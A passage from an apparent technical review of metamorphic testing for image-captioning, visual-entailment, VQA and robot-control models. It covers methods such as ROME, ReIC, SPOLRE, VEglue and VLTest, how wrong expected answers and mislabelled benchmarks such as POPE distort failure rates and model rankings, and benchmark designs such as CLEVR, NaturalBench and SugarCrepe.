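Yu and colleagues compared MetaIC with a much simpler test, in which they blurred or sheared the photographs, or changed their brightness or contrast, and required the caption to stay the same. Only 12.9% to 41.2% of the pairs that this test reported contained an error. They warn that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the edits come from DeepTest, which they describe as designed for image classifiers. But the result makes sense, because a system that changes its caption from "a man on a surfboard" to "a surfer on a wave" may well be right both times.

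### Removing objects and cropping photographs

ROME, a later method from Yu and co-workers, removes objects from an image and uses an inpainting model to fill the holes with a plausible background. Xie, Li and Chen (2023) describe ROME's two relations in *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction*. The new caption may name only objects from the old caption, and it must not name any kind of object that ROME has removed entirely.

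An accurate captioning system can violate either relation. If a bus is removed from a street scene, the new caption may mention the shop behind it, which the old caption didn't. The other relation assumes that the object is removed completely. Xie and colleagues show a photograph in which ROME erased a cat's body but left its head. A caption that mentions a cat would be correct, but ROME would count it as an error.

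To avoid pasting or erasing objects, Xie and colleagues' ReIC crops, stretches or rotates the whole photograph, so some objects stay in view and others leave it. To work out which, ReIC first uses a detector to locate each object named in the original caption. If the detector finds no match, ReIC hides one region of the image at a time and runs the captioning system again. It hides each region three times, once each with a blur, a black block and inpainting. If the word "beer" disappears from the caption all three times, the beer is probably in that region.

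ReIC then calculates how much of the object's area is still in the picture:

- If at least 90% remains, the new caption must name the object.
- If at most 20% remains, the new caption must not name it.
- If the share is in between, ReIC doesn't check the object.

Many tests lack the third rule, which is sensible because when a crop cuts a dog in half, a caption can be good whether or not it mentions the dog. When Xie and colleagues chose the first crop of each photograph at random, 1,234 of the 2,220 objects named in one model's captions fell into the middle group. When they chose crops to avoid this, the number dropped to 352.

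But the area left after a crop is only a rough measure of whether people would recognise an object. A crop that removes a clock's hands may leave more than 90% of the clock, and a crop that leaves only a cat's face may keep less than 20% of the cat. A caption that still mentions the cat would be right, but ReIC would report the cat as invented.

Three graduate students checked ReIC's results on five captioning systems. When each object was counted separately, 75.7% to 92.4% of the reported violations were real, depending on the system, the dataset and the edit. The students also checked the tests that passed, and Xie and colleagues used this to estimate that ReIC had found 68.9% to 90.6% of the real violations. Precision alone doesn't measure how many violations were missed, because a test that reports a few obvious errors and misses hundreds of others can still have a precision of 100%.

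Xie and colleagues also measured how much ReIC's precision depends on the way it compares words. ReIC treats two nouns as the same object if their meanings are close or if one is a more general term for the other, as "person" is for "man". Without this step, precision for the OFA model on stretched photographs fell from 79.3% to 50.3%, so about half of the reported failures were false, even though the image edits were the same. Some false failures remained even with the step, such as when ReIC treated "outfit" and "shirt" as different objects.

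### Moving objects around

*SPOLRE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes the layout of a photograph. It relies on the idea that moving, rotating, resizing or mirroring objects doesn't change what kinds of objects a picture contains or how many there are. The program finds the outline of each object, rearranges the outlines and has an image generator create a new picture from them.

Unlike MetaIC, SPOLRE compares the new caption with one that a person wrote for the original photograph. Every object in the human caption must also appear in the new one, and if the new caption gives a number, it must match the count from a segmentation model, which divides an image into labelled regions. SPOLRE therefore still relies on a known answer, which it transfers from the seed to the variant, and it needs both the human caption and the count to be correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong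 reference captions can cause false failures.

In SPOLRE, as in MetaRA, edits count as harmless by definition. In practice, an edit can place one object over another and hide it, or the generator can produce a flash drive that nobody would recognise. The phrase "semantic preserving" in SPOLRE's full title also covers only the kinds and numbers of objects. If a cup moves from the table to the floor, the caption "a cup on a table" becomes false, but SPOLRE would still pass it because the cup and the table are both in the picture.

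Liu and colleagues ran SPOLRE, MetaIC and ROME on seven captioning systems, using the same 200 seeds, and had two people review the reports. Average precision was 91.6% for SPOLRE, 85.7% for MetaIC without overlapping objects, 83.4% for MetaIC with overlap and 66.5% for ROME. They attribute ROME's low precision partly to incomplete or unnatural removals, which fits the cat's head that Xie and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues developed SPOLRE themselves, but their explanation for ROME's low precision is plausible.

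Microsoft's captioning service left out objects more often than the other systems. Liu and colleagues suggest that the service avoids describing objects that look unnatural, and that SPOLRE's random moves produce strange layouts. If a zebra floats above a field at an odd angle, a system may detect it but leave it out of the caption. SPOLRE reports an omission whether or not the system detected the zebra, so the results depend on whether leaving out a detected object counts as an error.

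### Erasing the girl from the picture and the sentence

In visual entailment, a model receives an image and a sentence and labels the pair "entailment" if the image shows the sentence to be true, "contradiction" if the two conflict, or "neutral" if the image doesn't settle whether the sentence is true. *VEglue* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines three relations for this task, all of which start from a pair labelled "entailment". Such a pair might combine a photograph of a seated boy, a girl standing near him and a door with a sentence that mentions the two children but not the door.

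- If VEglue erases the girl from the photograph and from the sentence, the label should still be "entailment".
- If it erases her only from the photograph, the label should change to "contradiction".
- If it erases the door, the label should still be "entailment".

Erasing the girl from the photograph changes the answer, and also erasing her from the sentence changes it back. This is the reverse of the earlier case with the red car and the blue van, where neither edit alone changed the answer but both together did.

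To do this, VEglue must match the words in the sentence to parts of the photograph. ChatGPT splits the sentence into descriptions such as "girl stands nearby", a second model finds the region that matches each description, and an inpainting model fills the hole left when an object is removed. If the second model mistakes the boy for the girl, VEglue erases the boy from the photograph and the girl from the sentence. The remaining sentence describes a boy who is no longer in the photograph, so the test wrongly fails a model that correctly answers "contradiction".

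Unlike many developers of such tests, Chang and colleagues checked the tests as well as the reported failures. Three people examined a random sample of 100 tests and judged that 92.6% had the correct expected label. The figure was 97.2% for erasing an unmentioned object, 91.0% for erasing a mentioned object from the photograph only, and 89.5% for the joint edit, which gives the program the most chances to go wrong. Chang and colleagues attribute the bad tests mainly to wrong links between words and image regions.

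They made the same check for some simpler edits. Only 62.7% of the tests with a zoom blur had the correct label, because the blur could make objects unrecognisable. The figure for word substitution was 80.3%, because the program sometimes replaced a word with its opposite. Both edits were supposed to leave the label unchanged, but they did so less often than VEglue's edits, which remove whole objects. A large edit can still have a predictable effect if the tester knows what it removes.

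The relation that expects "contradiction" can also reject reasonable answers, because VEglue counts every other label as a failure. If the photograph shows two girls and VEglue erases one, the sentence may still be true. Even if there was only one girl, she could be standing just outside the frame, so "neutral" would be a defensible answer.

This choice may greatly affect the results. A model based on ALBEF failed 95.1% of these tests, and GPT-4V, the most robust of the four systems in the study, failed 35.4%. An answer of "entailment" fails to account for the missing girl, but "neutral" may account for her absence and reflect a stricter standard for what a photograph can prove. Counting these two answers separately would show how many of the failures are clear mistakes.

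### Robots that follow instructions

Metamorphic relations can also apply to movements. A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction such as "Pick the apple" into a series of motor commands. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five such models with two simulated robots and four tasks, for 9,320 pairs of runs in total.

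Simulated robot tasks already have a partial oracle. The simulator tracks every object, so a program can check whether the robot is holding the apple at the end. But someone has to write such a check for each task, and it doesn't cover how the robot got there, so a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the apple still passes.

Valle and colleagues therefore use the Fréchet distance to compare the paths of the robot's hand in two runs. If a dog's owner walks one path and the dog walks the other, and both may vary their speed but never turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both reach the end.

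Three of their relations are invariance relations. The tester changes "Pick the apple" to "Grab the apple", adds an object far from the apple, or adjusts the lighting slightly. The distance between the two paths must then be at most about δ, a tolerance that the tester chooses. The other two relations are directional. After the instruction "Don't pick the apple", the paths must differ by at least about δ. If the tester moves the apple by a distance ‖Δp‖, the distance d between the paths must satisfy

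α‖Δp‖ ≲ d ≲ β‖Δp‖.

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 2, moving the apple 10 centimetres should change the path by roughly 5 to 20 centimetres. A smaller change suggests the robot hasn't adapted to the new position, and a larger one suggests it has overreacted.

The conditions are harder to meet for a robot's movements than for a question about a photograph. "How many mugs are on the table?" has one correct answer, but a robot can reach an apple by many good paths. If it reaches from the left in one run and from the right in the next, it violates the invariance relation, though it may have done the task correctly both times. Even without an edit, two runs may differ because the models are not fully deterministic. The tolerance has to be larger than this ordinary variation, or the test will report failures that the edit did not cause. A tester could estimate the variation by running the original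 instruction several times. Valle and colleagues compared three levels of strictness to see how strictness affected the failures they found.

The relocation relation can also fail because of obstacles. If the apple moves a few centimetres and ends up behind a box, the robot may have to take a completely different route. This detour is sensible, but it would exceed the upper limit and so count as an overreaction. The relation is most reliable when nothing stands between the robot and either of the apple's positions.

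The relation for "Don't pick the apple" has the opposite problem of being too easy to satisfy. Any path that differs enough from the original will pass, even if the robot just takes a detour and still picks up the apple. The simulator's check for whether the robot is holding the apple would catch this. But it would not detect that a robot moves smoothly in normal light and jerks towards the apple when the room gets a little darker, as long as it picks up the apple both times. Valle and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check, with several relations and carefully chosen tolerances.

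## How do wrong expected answers distort test results?

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 variants and expects the seed's answer for all of them, although the edits changed the correct answer for 150. On those 150, the test reports a false failure whenever the model gives the new correct answer, and misses a real failure whenever the model repeats the old, now wrong answer. How often each happens depends on the model, so these test errors can distort comparisons between models as well as the failure rates.

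### How a better model can look worse

Let q be the share of variants whose correct answer changed, and f the model's failure rate on the remaining variants. Let g be the share of the changed cases in which the model keeps the old answer. A test that assumes invariance counts every departure from the old answer as a failure, so it reports a rate of

(1 − q)f + q(1 − g).

The true failure rate is

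(1 − q)f + qg.

The two formulas treat the unchanged cases alike. In the changed cases, the test counts the times the model dropped the old answer as failures, when it should count the times the model kept it. The second formula assumes that a model that drops the old answer gives the right new one. That is always true when there are only two possible labels, but in visual question answering a model can replace an outdated answer with another wrong one, which makes its true failure rate higher than the formula gives.

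The following numbers are made up to illustrate the effect, with q = 0.15 and 1,000 variants.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate where the answer is unchanged (f) | 10% | 12% |
| Old answer kept where the answer changed (g) | 10% | 60% |
| Real failures among the 850 unchanged cases | 85 | 102 |
| Correct new answers that the test reports as failures | 135 | 60 |
| Outdated answers that the test passes | 15 | 90 |
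| **Reported failure rate** | **22.0%** | **16.2%** |
| **True failure rate** | **10.0%** | **19.2%** |

Model A fails about half as often as model B, but its reported failure rate is higher. Of its 220 reported failures, 135 are correct answers to edited inputs. Model B gets a better score because it often repeats the original answer, which is still marked correct even though the edit has made it wrong.

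Subtracting the second formula from the first gives q(1 − 2g). The test therefore overstates the failure rate of a model that keeps fewer than half of the outdated answers, and understates it for a model that keeps more than half. A perfect model would have a reported failure rate of 15%. A model that always repeated its correct answer to the seed would have a reported rate of 0% and a true rate of 15%. The same weakness let the models that nearly always answered "0" pass MetaVQA's invariance tests.

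A small share of bad edits can reverse the order of two models. The order is wrong whenever q times the difference in g is larger than (1 − q) times the difference in f. Models A and B differ by 0.5 in g and 0.02 in f, so their order flips once q exceeds about 3.8%.

### Correcting the rate afterwards

A tester who knows how often a test makes mistakes can correct the rate it reports. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, a method for choosing a VLM for a new set of images, use a standard formula for this. They apply it to a detector that flags questions whose image suggests the wrong answer, but it works for failure rates too:

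true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. For model A, the test flags 85 of 100 wrong outputs and 135 of 900 correct ones, or 0.22 of all outputs. The formula gives (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.10, which is the true error rate.

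But these error rates depend on the model. For model B, the test reports only 53% of the wrong outputs as failures, along with 7.4% of the correct ones. If the tester applied model A's error rates to model B, the corrected failure rate would be 1.7%, when the true rate is 19.2%. To use the formula safely, the tester has to check a sample of outputs from each model, including some that passed.

### What happened to 148,314 candidate failures

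Duan and colleagues had a judge, Llama-4-Maverick, examine every candidate failure from the main configuration of VLTest. It reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failure | 121,235 | 81.7% |
| The correct answer had changed | 21,961 | 14.8% |
| Invalid input, or the judge could not decide | 3,065 | 2.1% |
| The output was correct in other words | 2,053 | 1.4% |

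The judge did not confirm nearly one in five candidate failures, usually because the edit had changed the correct answer. The judge also makes mistakes, although human annotators agreed with roughly nine in ten of the confirmed failures they checked.

All 2,053 outputs that were correct but worded differently from the expected answer came from visual question answering, where they made up 3.2% of the candidates. They couldn't occur in the other two tasks, where the only answers are "match" and "no match". A test that only looked for a change in the output would do somewhat worse on visual question answering, because in 6.4% of the cases where the output changed, the model had switched from one accepted answer to another. VLTest didn't count these cases as candidates.

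If only a share c of N candidates are real failures, the true count is cN. Counting all N as failures therefore overstates it by (N − cN) / cN, or 1/c − 1. The next table gives the range of c across the six pairings of model and task, and the resulting overstatement.

| Edit | Confirmed | Overstatement if every candidate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 86.3% to 91.6% | 9% to 16% |
| Text only | 77.0% to 86.8% | 15% to 30% |
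| Image and text | 75.0% to 83.0% | 20% to 33% |

Joint edits had the lowest confirmation rates because either edit or their combination can change the answer. Among single edits, text edits to statements about pairs of photographs had the lowest rates, at 77.0% and 77.1% for the two models. Text edits to captions and questions had rates between 82.7% and 86.8%.

Duan and colleagues attribute the low rates to counts and quantifiers. Suppose the left photograph shows two dogs, the right one shows three, and the statement is "Both images contain exactly two dogs". The statement is false, but if a paraphraser shortens it to "Both images contain two dogs", it arguably becomes true, since three dogs include two. A question such as "What colour is the dog?" does not depend on an exact count or quantifier, so a loose paraphrase will often do no harm.

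### Comparing test generators

Researchers often judge a method for generating tests by how many failures it finds. If they count suspected failures without confirming them, a method can score higher by producing edits that change the correct answer, because a model that answers the edited input correctly is marked wrong when the expected answer hasn't been updated.

Duan and colleagues tested VLTest with and without the filters that discard variants whose correct answer has probably changed. Across three pairings of model and task, an average of 81.6% of candidate failures were confirmed as real with the filters and 71.8% without them. At these rates, a raw count of candidates would overstate the number of real failures by about 23% with the filters and 39% without them. If the unfiltered version produced 1,100 candidates and the filtered one 1,000, the unfiltered version would seem 10%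 better, but it would have found only about 790 real failures, compared with 816 for the filtered version.

The confirmation rate also depends on the model under test. In the example with models A and B, 39% of model A's reported failures are real, compared with 63% of model B's. A better model makes fewer real mistakes and gives more correct new answers that look like mistakes, so a smaller share of its reported failures are real. With f = 0.02, g = 0.05 and the same edits, the share would be 11%. VLTest's breakdown covers older models fine-tuned for particular tasks. If a much stronger model were tested with the same variants, most of its reported failures could be false.

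### Failures that never become candidates

Confirming candidate failures removes the false ones, but it can't recover real failures that the test missed. If a model repeats the old answer after an edit changes the correct one, its output still matches the reference answer, so the variant never becomes a candidate.

VLTest's results allow a rough estimate of how common this is. Without the filters, Duan and colleagues confirmed 46 failures per 1,000 single edits, where half the edits were to images and half to text. They confirmed 71.8% of candidate failures, so there were about 64 candidates, 18 of them unconfirmed. But the judge's verdicts on the random sample of unfiltered variants suggest that about 174 per 1,000 were invalid or had a new answer. At most about 18 of these can have been candidates, so the models apparently kept giving the old answer on the other 156.

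This estimate is crude. Some of the 156 variants were invalid and had no right answer, and the judge will have rejected others by mistake. VLTest also starts with the paraphrases closest to the original, which probably change the answer less often than randomly chosen ones would. Even so, more than two-thirds of the 156 would have to be excluded before the missed failures were fewer than the 46 confirmed ones.

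Duan and colleagues conclude that counting changed outputs overstates failures, which is true of the candidates they examined. But if g was as high as it appears from these figures, missed failures outnumbered false ones, so the models' true failure rate on all the variants was higher than the reported rate. Someone would have to check a sample of variants that passed to settle this. VLTest's judge examined such variants only when it needed them for comparison with a joint edit.

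### When the model is wrong before and after the edit

A test can also miss a failure when the edit doesn't change the correct answer. If a model answers "Sydney" to both "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?", it satisfies the invariance relation even though both answers are wrong.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often this happens in tests of text-only models. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models had to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate the sentiment of a text, or name the relation between two people or things in it.

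Cho and colleagues chose labelled datasets so that they could also check the output for each original input. The results, which are rounded, were as follows:

| | Original output correct | Original output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The original output was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those, so a tester without labels would have passed them. In the 11% of tests where the original output was correct but the relation was violated, any real mistake was probably in the output for the edited input, where the original input's label could not have revealed it.

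The labels probably make the 27% look somewhat worse than it is. For relation extraction, the dataset lists several valid relations for each text, but Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the right answer, so a model that named another valid relation counted as wrong. In 57% of tests on this task, the metamorphic relation held even though the original output was marked wrong. But the other tasks show the same pattern. In question answering, the metamorphic relation held despite a wrong original output in 21% of tests, while both checks found a fault in only 3%.

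Duan and colleagues avoid this kind of missed failure by using only seeds that the model answers correctly. Between 61% and 84% of the seeds they sampled met this condition and still had the same answer after the VQGAN rebuilt the image. This method requires labels again, and the tester learns nothing about how edits affect the remaining seeds.

### Checking violations by hand

Three of the researchers on the language-model study divided 967 violations among themselves and judged 62% of them to be real faults. (The paper's introduction instead gives 937 violations and about 60%.) They had sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that was rarely violated counted as much as one that was violated thousands of times. The share of real faults among all the violations could therefore be quite different from 62%.

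Bad edits caused the most false failures. Some changed the text too much when the answer was supposed to stay the same. In one test of spelling mistakes, "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a person might also fail to understand. Other edits changed the text too little when the answer was supposed to change.

The rest of the false failures came mostly from comparing outputs. Cho and colleagues used a similarity score to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. In question answering, 31% of the false failures arose because the score didn't match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the passage gives no answer. In relation extraction, 24% arose because more than one answer was right. For example, a model could correctly output "son" one time and "successor" the next for how Charles I and Charles II were related. The task of deciding whether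 one sentence follows from another had no such problems, because the model had to choose one of three labels.

Repeating a test does not reliably remove false failures caused by bad edits. Cho and colleagues took the 99,099 tests that had violated a relation and ran each of them nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46% of the false failures caused by bad edits recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. If an edit has changed the correct answer, a good model will give the new answer every time, so the test fails each time. Keeping only the failures that recur in every run would remove much of the random variation, but it would also keep more than twice as large a share of the bad edits as of the real faults.

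### Mistakes in the original labels

Even a harmless edit leads to a wrong verdict if the seed's label was already wrong. The best-documented case is POPE, a benchmark for object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that isn't in the image. POPE pairs 500 photographs from COCO with questions such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" and takes the expected answers from COCO's annotations. Each of its three versions has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no". The absent objects are chosen at random in one version, from common objects in another, and from objects that often appear with those in the photograph in the third.

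*Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) corrected some of POPE's labels, including a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people go through all 500 images and agree on a label for each question.

| POPE's label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

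The wrong "yes" labels mostly involved a similar or related object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels involved things that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. They ranked the models by F1, a score that combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. Two models from the same family changed places dramatically:

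| | InternVL2.5-26B | InternVL2.5-78B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank before and after | 1st → 10th | 12th → 2nd |
| F1 before and after | 90.1% → 91.3% | 88.7% → 94.1% |
| Objects missed before and after | 98 → 12 | 254 → 78 |
| "Yes" answers with the original labels | 54.0% | 43.7% |

The two formulas from the start of the section help explain this if q is now the share of questions with a wrong label and g is the share of those on which the model gives the labelled answer. Most of POPE's wrong labels are "yes", so they favour a model that readily answers "yes". The larger model answered "yes" less often, and many of the objects it had supposedly missed were absent or ambiguous.

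The wrong labels also hid hallucinations. In the version with random absent objects, the number of absent objects that InternVL2.5-26B reported as present rose from 60 to 111 after the correction, and for most models it nearly doubled. The models had made some of the same mistakes as the COCO annotators, who had labeled absent objects as present, so the original benchmark had marked those answers as correct.

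The changes in rank look more dramatic than they are. Originally, 11 of the 17 models were within 1.3 points of one another, so a small change in score could move a model several places. Neuhaus and Hein also corrected labels and removed ambiguous questions in one step, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

Corrected labels don't always change a ranking much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. Of the images that came from ImageNet and that Guo could check, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo rescored 103 models with corrected labels, the models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The best model gained credit for 26% of its original errors and lost credit for 13% of its original successes. These changes nearly cancelled out, and its accuracy rose from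 64.3% to 65.3%. Wrong labels reorder models when they affect the models differently and the models are otherwise close, as they were on POPE.

### Wrong labels among the reported failures

New test sets made from older ones can have a higher rate of labelling errors than the originals. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that the error rate in benchmarks derived from ImageNet is 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate in ImageNet itself. One likely reason is that researchers often build harder benchmarks by keeping the items that models get wrong, which can include items where the model's answer was correct but the label was wrong.

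Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabelled by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

The effect also appears in VQA v2, the source of VLTest's questions. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators gave it, which doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Official answers were disputed for 19% of the 50,000 questions, a median of 44% of those that each model failed, and 66% of those that all six models failed. By these figures, all six models failed nearly half of the disputed questions but only about 6% of the others. The tests accepted only the official answer, so they marked other common answers wrong. VLTest's rule, which accepts any answer that at least four annotators gave, should reject fewer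 good answers.

The items that most models fail are therefore a sensible place to look for wrong labels. Mohammad and Younis had Claude Opus 5.5 check items on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label, and they dropped the 835 that it flagged. This efficiently finds wrong labels that lower good models' scores, but it won't find a wrong label that most models agree with, such as "yes" for broccoli when the plate holds parsley.

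Such a label can also get past a rule that admits only seeds the model answers correctly. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the broccoli question, so the parsley photograph becomes a seed. If the tester then brightens the photograph and the model answers "no", the test reports a failure, even though "no" was the correct answer all along. VLTest's judge might confirm the failure, because it takes the dataset's answer for the seed as given.

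## Can tests be built so that the answer is known in advance?

Testers can start from the answer and build an image and a question to match it. If they edit a labelled photograph instead, they have to work out afterwards whether the label still applies. Duan and colleagues compared earlier ways of testing VLMs and noted that many simply assume the old answer still holds, while a few get the answer from a rule or from human annotators. The answer is most certain when a program draws the whole scene. Testers who want photographs have to rely on people to list what is in them, check the questions, or inspect the edits.

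### A scene with three cubes

Suppose a program keeps a description of a scene with three cubes, where x is a cube's position from left to right.

| Cube | Colour | x |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | −2 |
| B | blue | 0 |
| C | red | 3 |

The program fills in a question template to get "How many red cubes are left of the blue cube?" It then computes the answer from the description:

1. Find the blue cubes. There is exactly one, B, so it's clear which cube the question means.
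2. Find the objects to the left of B, which are those with x below 0. Only A qualifies.
3. Keep the red cubes. A is red.
4. Count them. The answer is 1.

After an edit, the program changes the description, redraws the picture and repeats the four steps. If it dims the lights, the answer is still 1. If it moves C to x = −1, the answer becomes 2. If it paints C blue, step 1 finds two blue cubes, and the program rejects the question because the question could refer to either one.

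The program can also handle joint edits. Suppose it removes C from the scene and changes "left" to "right" in the question:

| | "left of the blue cube" | "right of the blue cube" |
|---|---|---|
| All three cubes | 1 | 1 |
| C removed | 1 | 0 |

Each edit alone preserves the answer, but together they change it, as with the red car and the blue van. Here the program finds the change by counting, whereas a person had to notice it in the photograph of the van.

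Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) used this method in *CLEVR* to make 100,000 images and about a million questions. Each image shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, and each question comes with a short program that computes its answer from the scene description. To stop models from scoring well by guessing common answers, Johnson and colleagues sampled the questions so that the possible answers to each kind of question were about equally common. A model given only the questions got about 12.5% of the colour questions right, which is what guessing among eight colours would give.

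A computed answer can still be wrong if the program's definition of a word differs from the reader's. Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to match the everyday meaning of words like "left" and "behind", so they defined them by the camera's direction. They also left gaps between objects to avoid borderline cases and made sure every object was at least partly visible. A tester who edits a scene has to repeat these checks. If an object moves behind a much larger cube, the program still counts it, but a model given only the picture can't because the object is hidden.

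The main drawback is that these tests are less realistic. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), a survey, notes that computer-generated images don't always reflect the lighting, variety of objects and ambiguity of real ones. Johnson and colleagues themselves warn that someone could hand-code a system that does well in CLEVR's small world and nowhere else, and they recommend using CLEVR alongside other datasets.

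### Circles and lines

Modern VLMs can fail on drawings simpler than CLEVR's. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested VLMs on seven tasks, including counting the points where two lines cross, naming the circled letter in a word, and counting the rows and columns of a grid. In each task, the numbers used to draw the picture also determine the answer.

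One task showed two circles of the same size and asked whether they overlapped or touched. The gap between the circles was d times their diameter, with d ranging from −0.25 to 0.5. The circles overlap if d is negative, just touch if it is 0, and are separate if it is positive, so d determines the answer even when the gap is hard to see. The smallest positive gap was 5% of the diameter, or less than three pixels in the smallest images.

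Four leading models of the time averaged 58.07% over the seven tasks, compared with 24% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 77.84%. Most models did better when the shapes or letters were farther apart, and Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at counting overlapping circles rose by 63 percentage points on the simplified images. This experiment would be hard to run with photographs, because a photographer can't easily vary one distance and keep everything else the same.

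### Questions computed from annotated photographs

A program can also compute answers about a photograph if people have first described its contents in a scene graph, which lists the objects, their properties and the relations between them. The best-known dataset of this kind is GQA, which *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (2019) describes as compositional questions over real-world images. The questions take little work to produce once the scene graphs exist. But a photograph always contains things that no annotator wrote down, unlike a CLEVR scene, whose description lists everything in it.

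Suppose the scene graph for a photograph of a field lists two sheep and a tree, but the annotator overlooked a third sheep and a fence. The missing entries affect some answers and not others:

| Question | Computed answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a tree?" | yes | yes |
| "Are there at least two sheep?" | yes | yes |
| "Is there a fence?" | no | yes |
| "How many sheep are there?" | 2 | 3 |

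If every entry in the graph is correct, finding more objects can't overturn the first two answers. A computed "no" or an exact count is reliable only if the list is also complete. So are answers to questions with "all" or "only", and to questions about "the sheep", which become unclear if there is a second one. A cautious tester could use computed answers only where the listed objects settle the question, and have a person check the rest. But the computed answers would then be mostly "yes", and a model that always answered "yes" would do well on them.

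Incorrect entries are a separate problem. Completing the list of objects would not have fixed POPE's wrong "yes" labels, for example.

### Pairs of photographs with opposite answers

People can check the answer to one question about a photograph without describing the whole photograph. They often use minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ slightly but have different correct answers. To build a contrast set, people who know the task make small changes to an existing test item, usually so that the correct answer changes, and record the new answer. Each item in the Winoground benchmark has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog". The model must match each caption to its photograph.

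*NaturalBench* (2024) applies a similar design to questions. Each item has two photographs and two questions, with answers arranged like this:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the dog lying down?" | yes | no |
| "Is the dog wearing a collar?" | no | yes |

A model that ignores the photographs and always gives the same answer to the same question is right for exactly one of the two photographs. Its accuracy is 50%, but it never gets all four answers in an item right. NaturalBench therefore also reports group accuracy, the share of items with four correct answers. A model that guessed at random would have a group accuracy of (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

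This design solves a common problem: models can often answer a benchmark's questions without seeing the images. NaturalBench reports that GPT-3.5, trained without images on half the questions from each of several popular benchmarks, did far better than chance on the other half, and sometimes as well as a VLM trained with the images. The same training on NaturalBench's own questions did not lift it above chance.

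People scored 92.1% in group accuracy, compared with 55.1% for OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, and 39.6% for GPT-4o. Group accuracy makes the models look worse than single-question accuracy does. o3 answered 86.1% of single questions correctly, and four independent answers at that rate would all be right about 55% of the time. GPT-4o answered 81.6% correctly, which would give about 44%, so its group accuracy is somewhat lower than independent errors would explain. One likely reason is that models tend to repeat an answer when the photograph changes, as the researchers observed in many of them.

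Making sure of the answers took a lot of human work. The researchers started with about 2,000 pairs of similar photographs, and annotators discarded around 800 because one caption could describe both. ChatGPT then wrote questions that were meant to have different answers for the two photographs. Two annotators answered each question, with "unanswerable" as an option, and the researchers kept the question only if the annotators agreed. One rejected question was whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, which was true in both photographs.

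NaturalBench uses pairs of photographs that earlier models had confused, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often a model fails on ordinary photographs. And because two photographs usually differ in many ways, a wrong answer doesn't show which difference caused the error. Testing a single edit to one photograph would narrow down the cause, if the tester could be sure how the edit affected the correct answer.

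### Spotting the wrong caption without the image

A test can have a correct answer key and still be invalid. Many benchmarks show a model a photograph with two captions, one true and one false, and ask it to pick the true one. If a program makes the false caption by swapping or replacing words, the result is often absurd. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "There is a words". These captions are certainly false, so the answer key is right, but anyone can reject them without seeing the photograph.

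Hsieh and colleagues tested this with two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. They compared these with 17 versions of CLIP, which also takes the image as input, on ten benchmark tasks. On nine of the ten, choosing the caption with the higher text score beat the best version of CLIP. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can connect words to images.

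They built a replacement, SugarCrepe, in three steps. First, ChatGPT wrote false captions that were fluent and made sense. For instance, "A man sitting in front of a laptop computer" became "A man standing in front of a laptop computer". Second, people compared the new captions with the photographs and removed any that were still true. If "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" becomes "a man and a girl sitting on a sofa", for example, the new caption may also be true.

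The third step removed the remaining clues. For each pair of captions, Hsieh and colleagues calculated a gap

g = M(true caption) − M(false caption),

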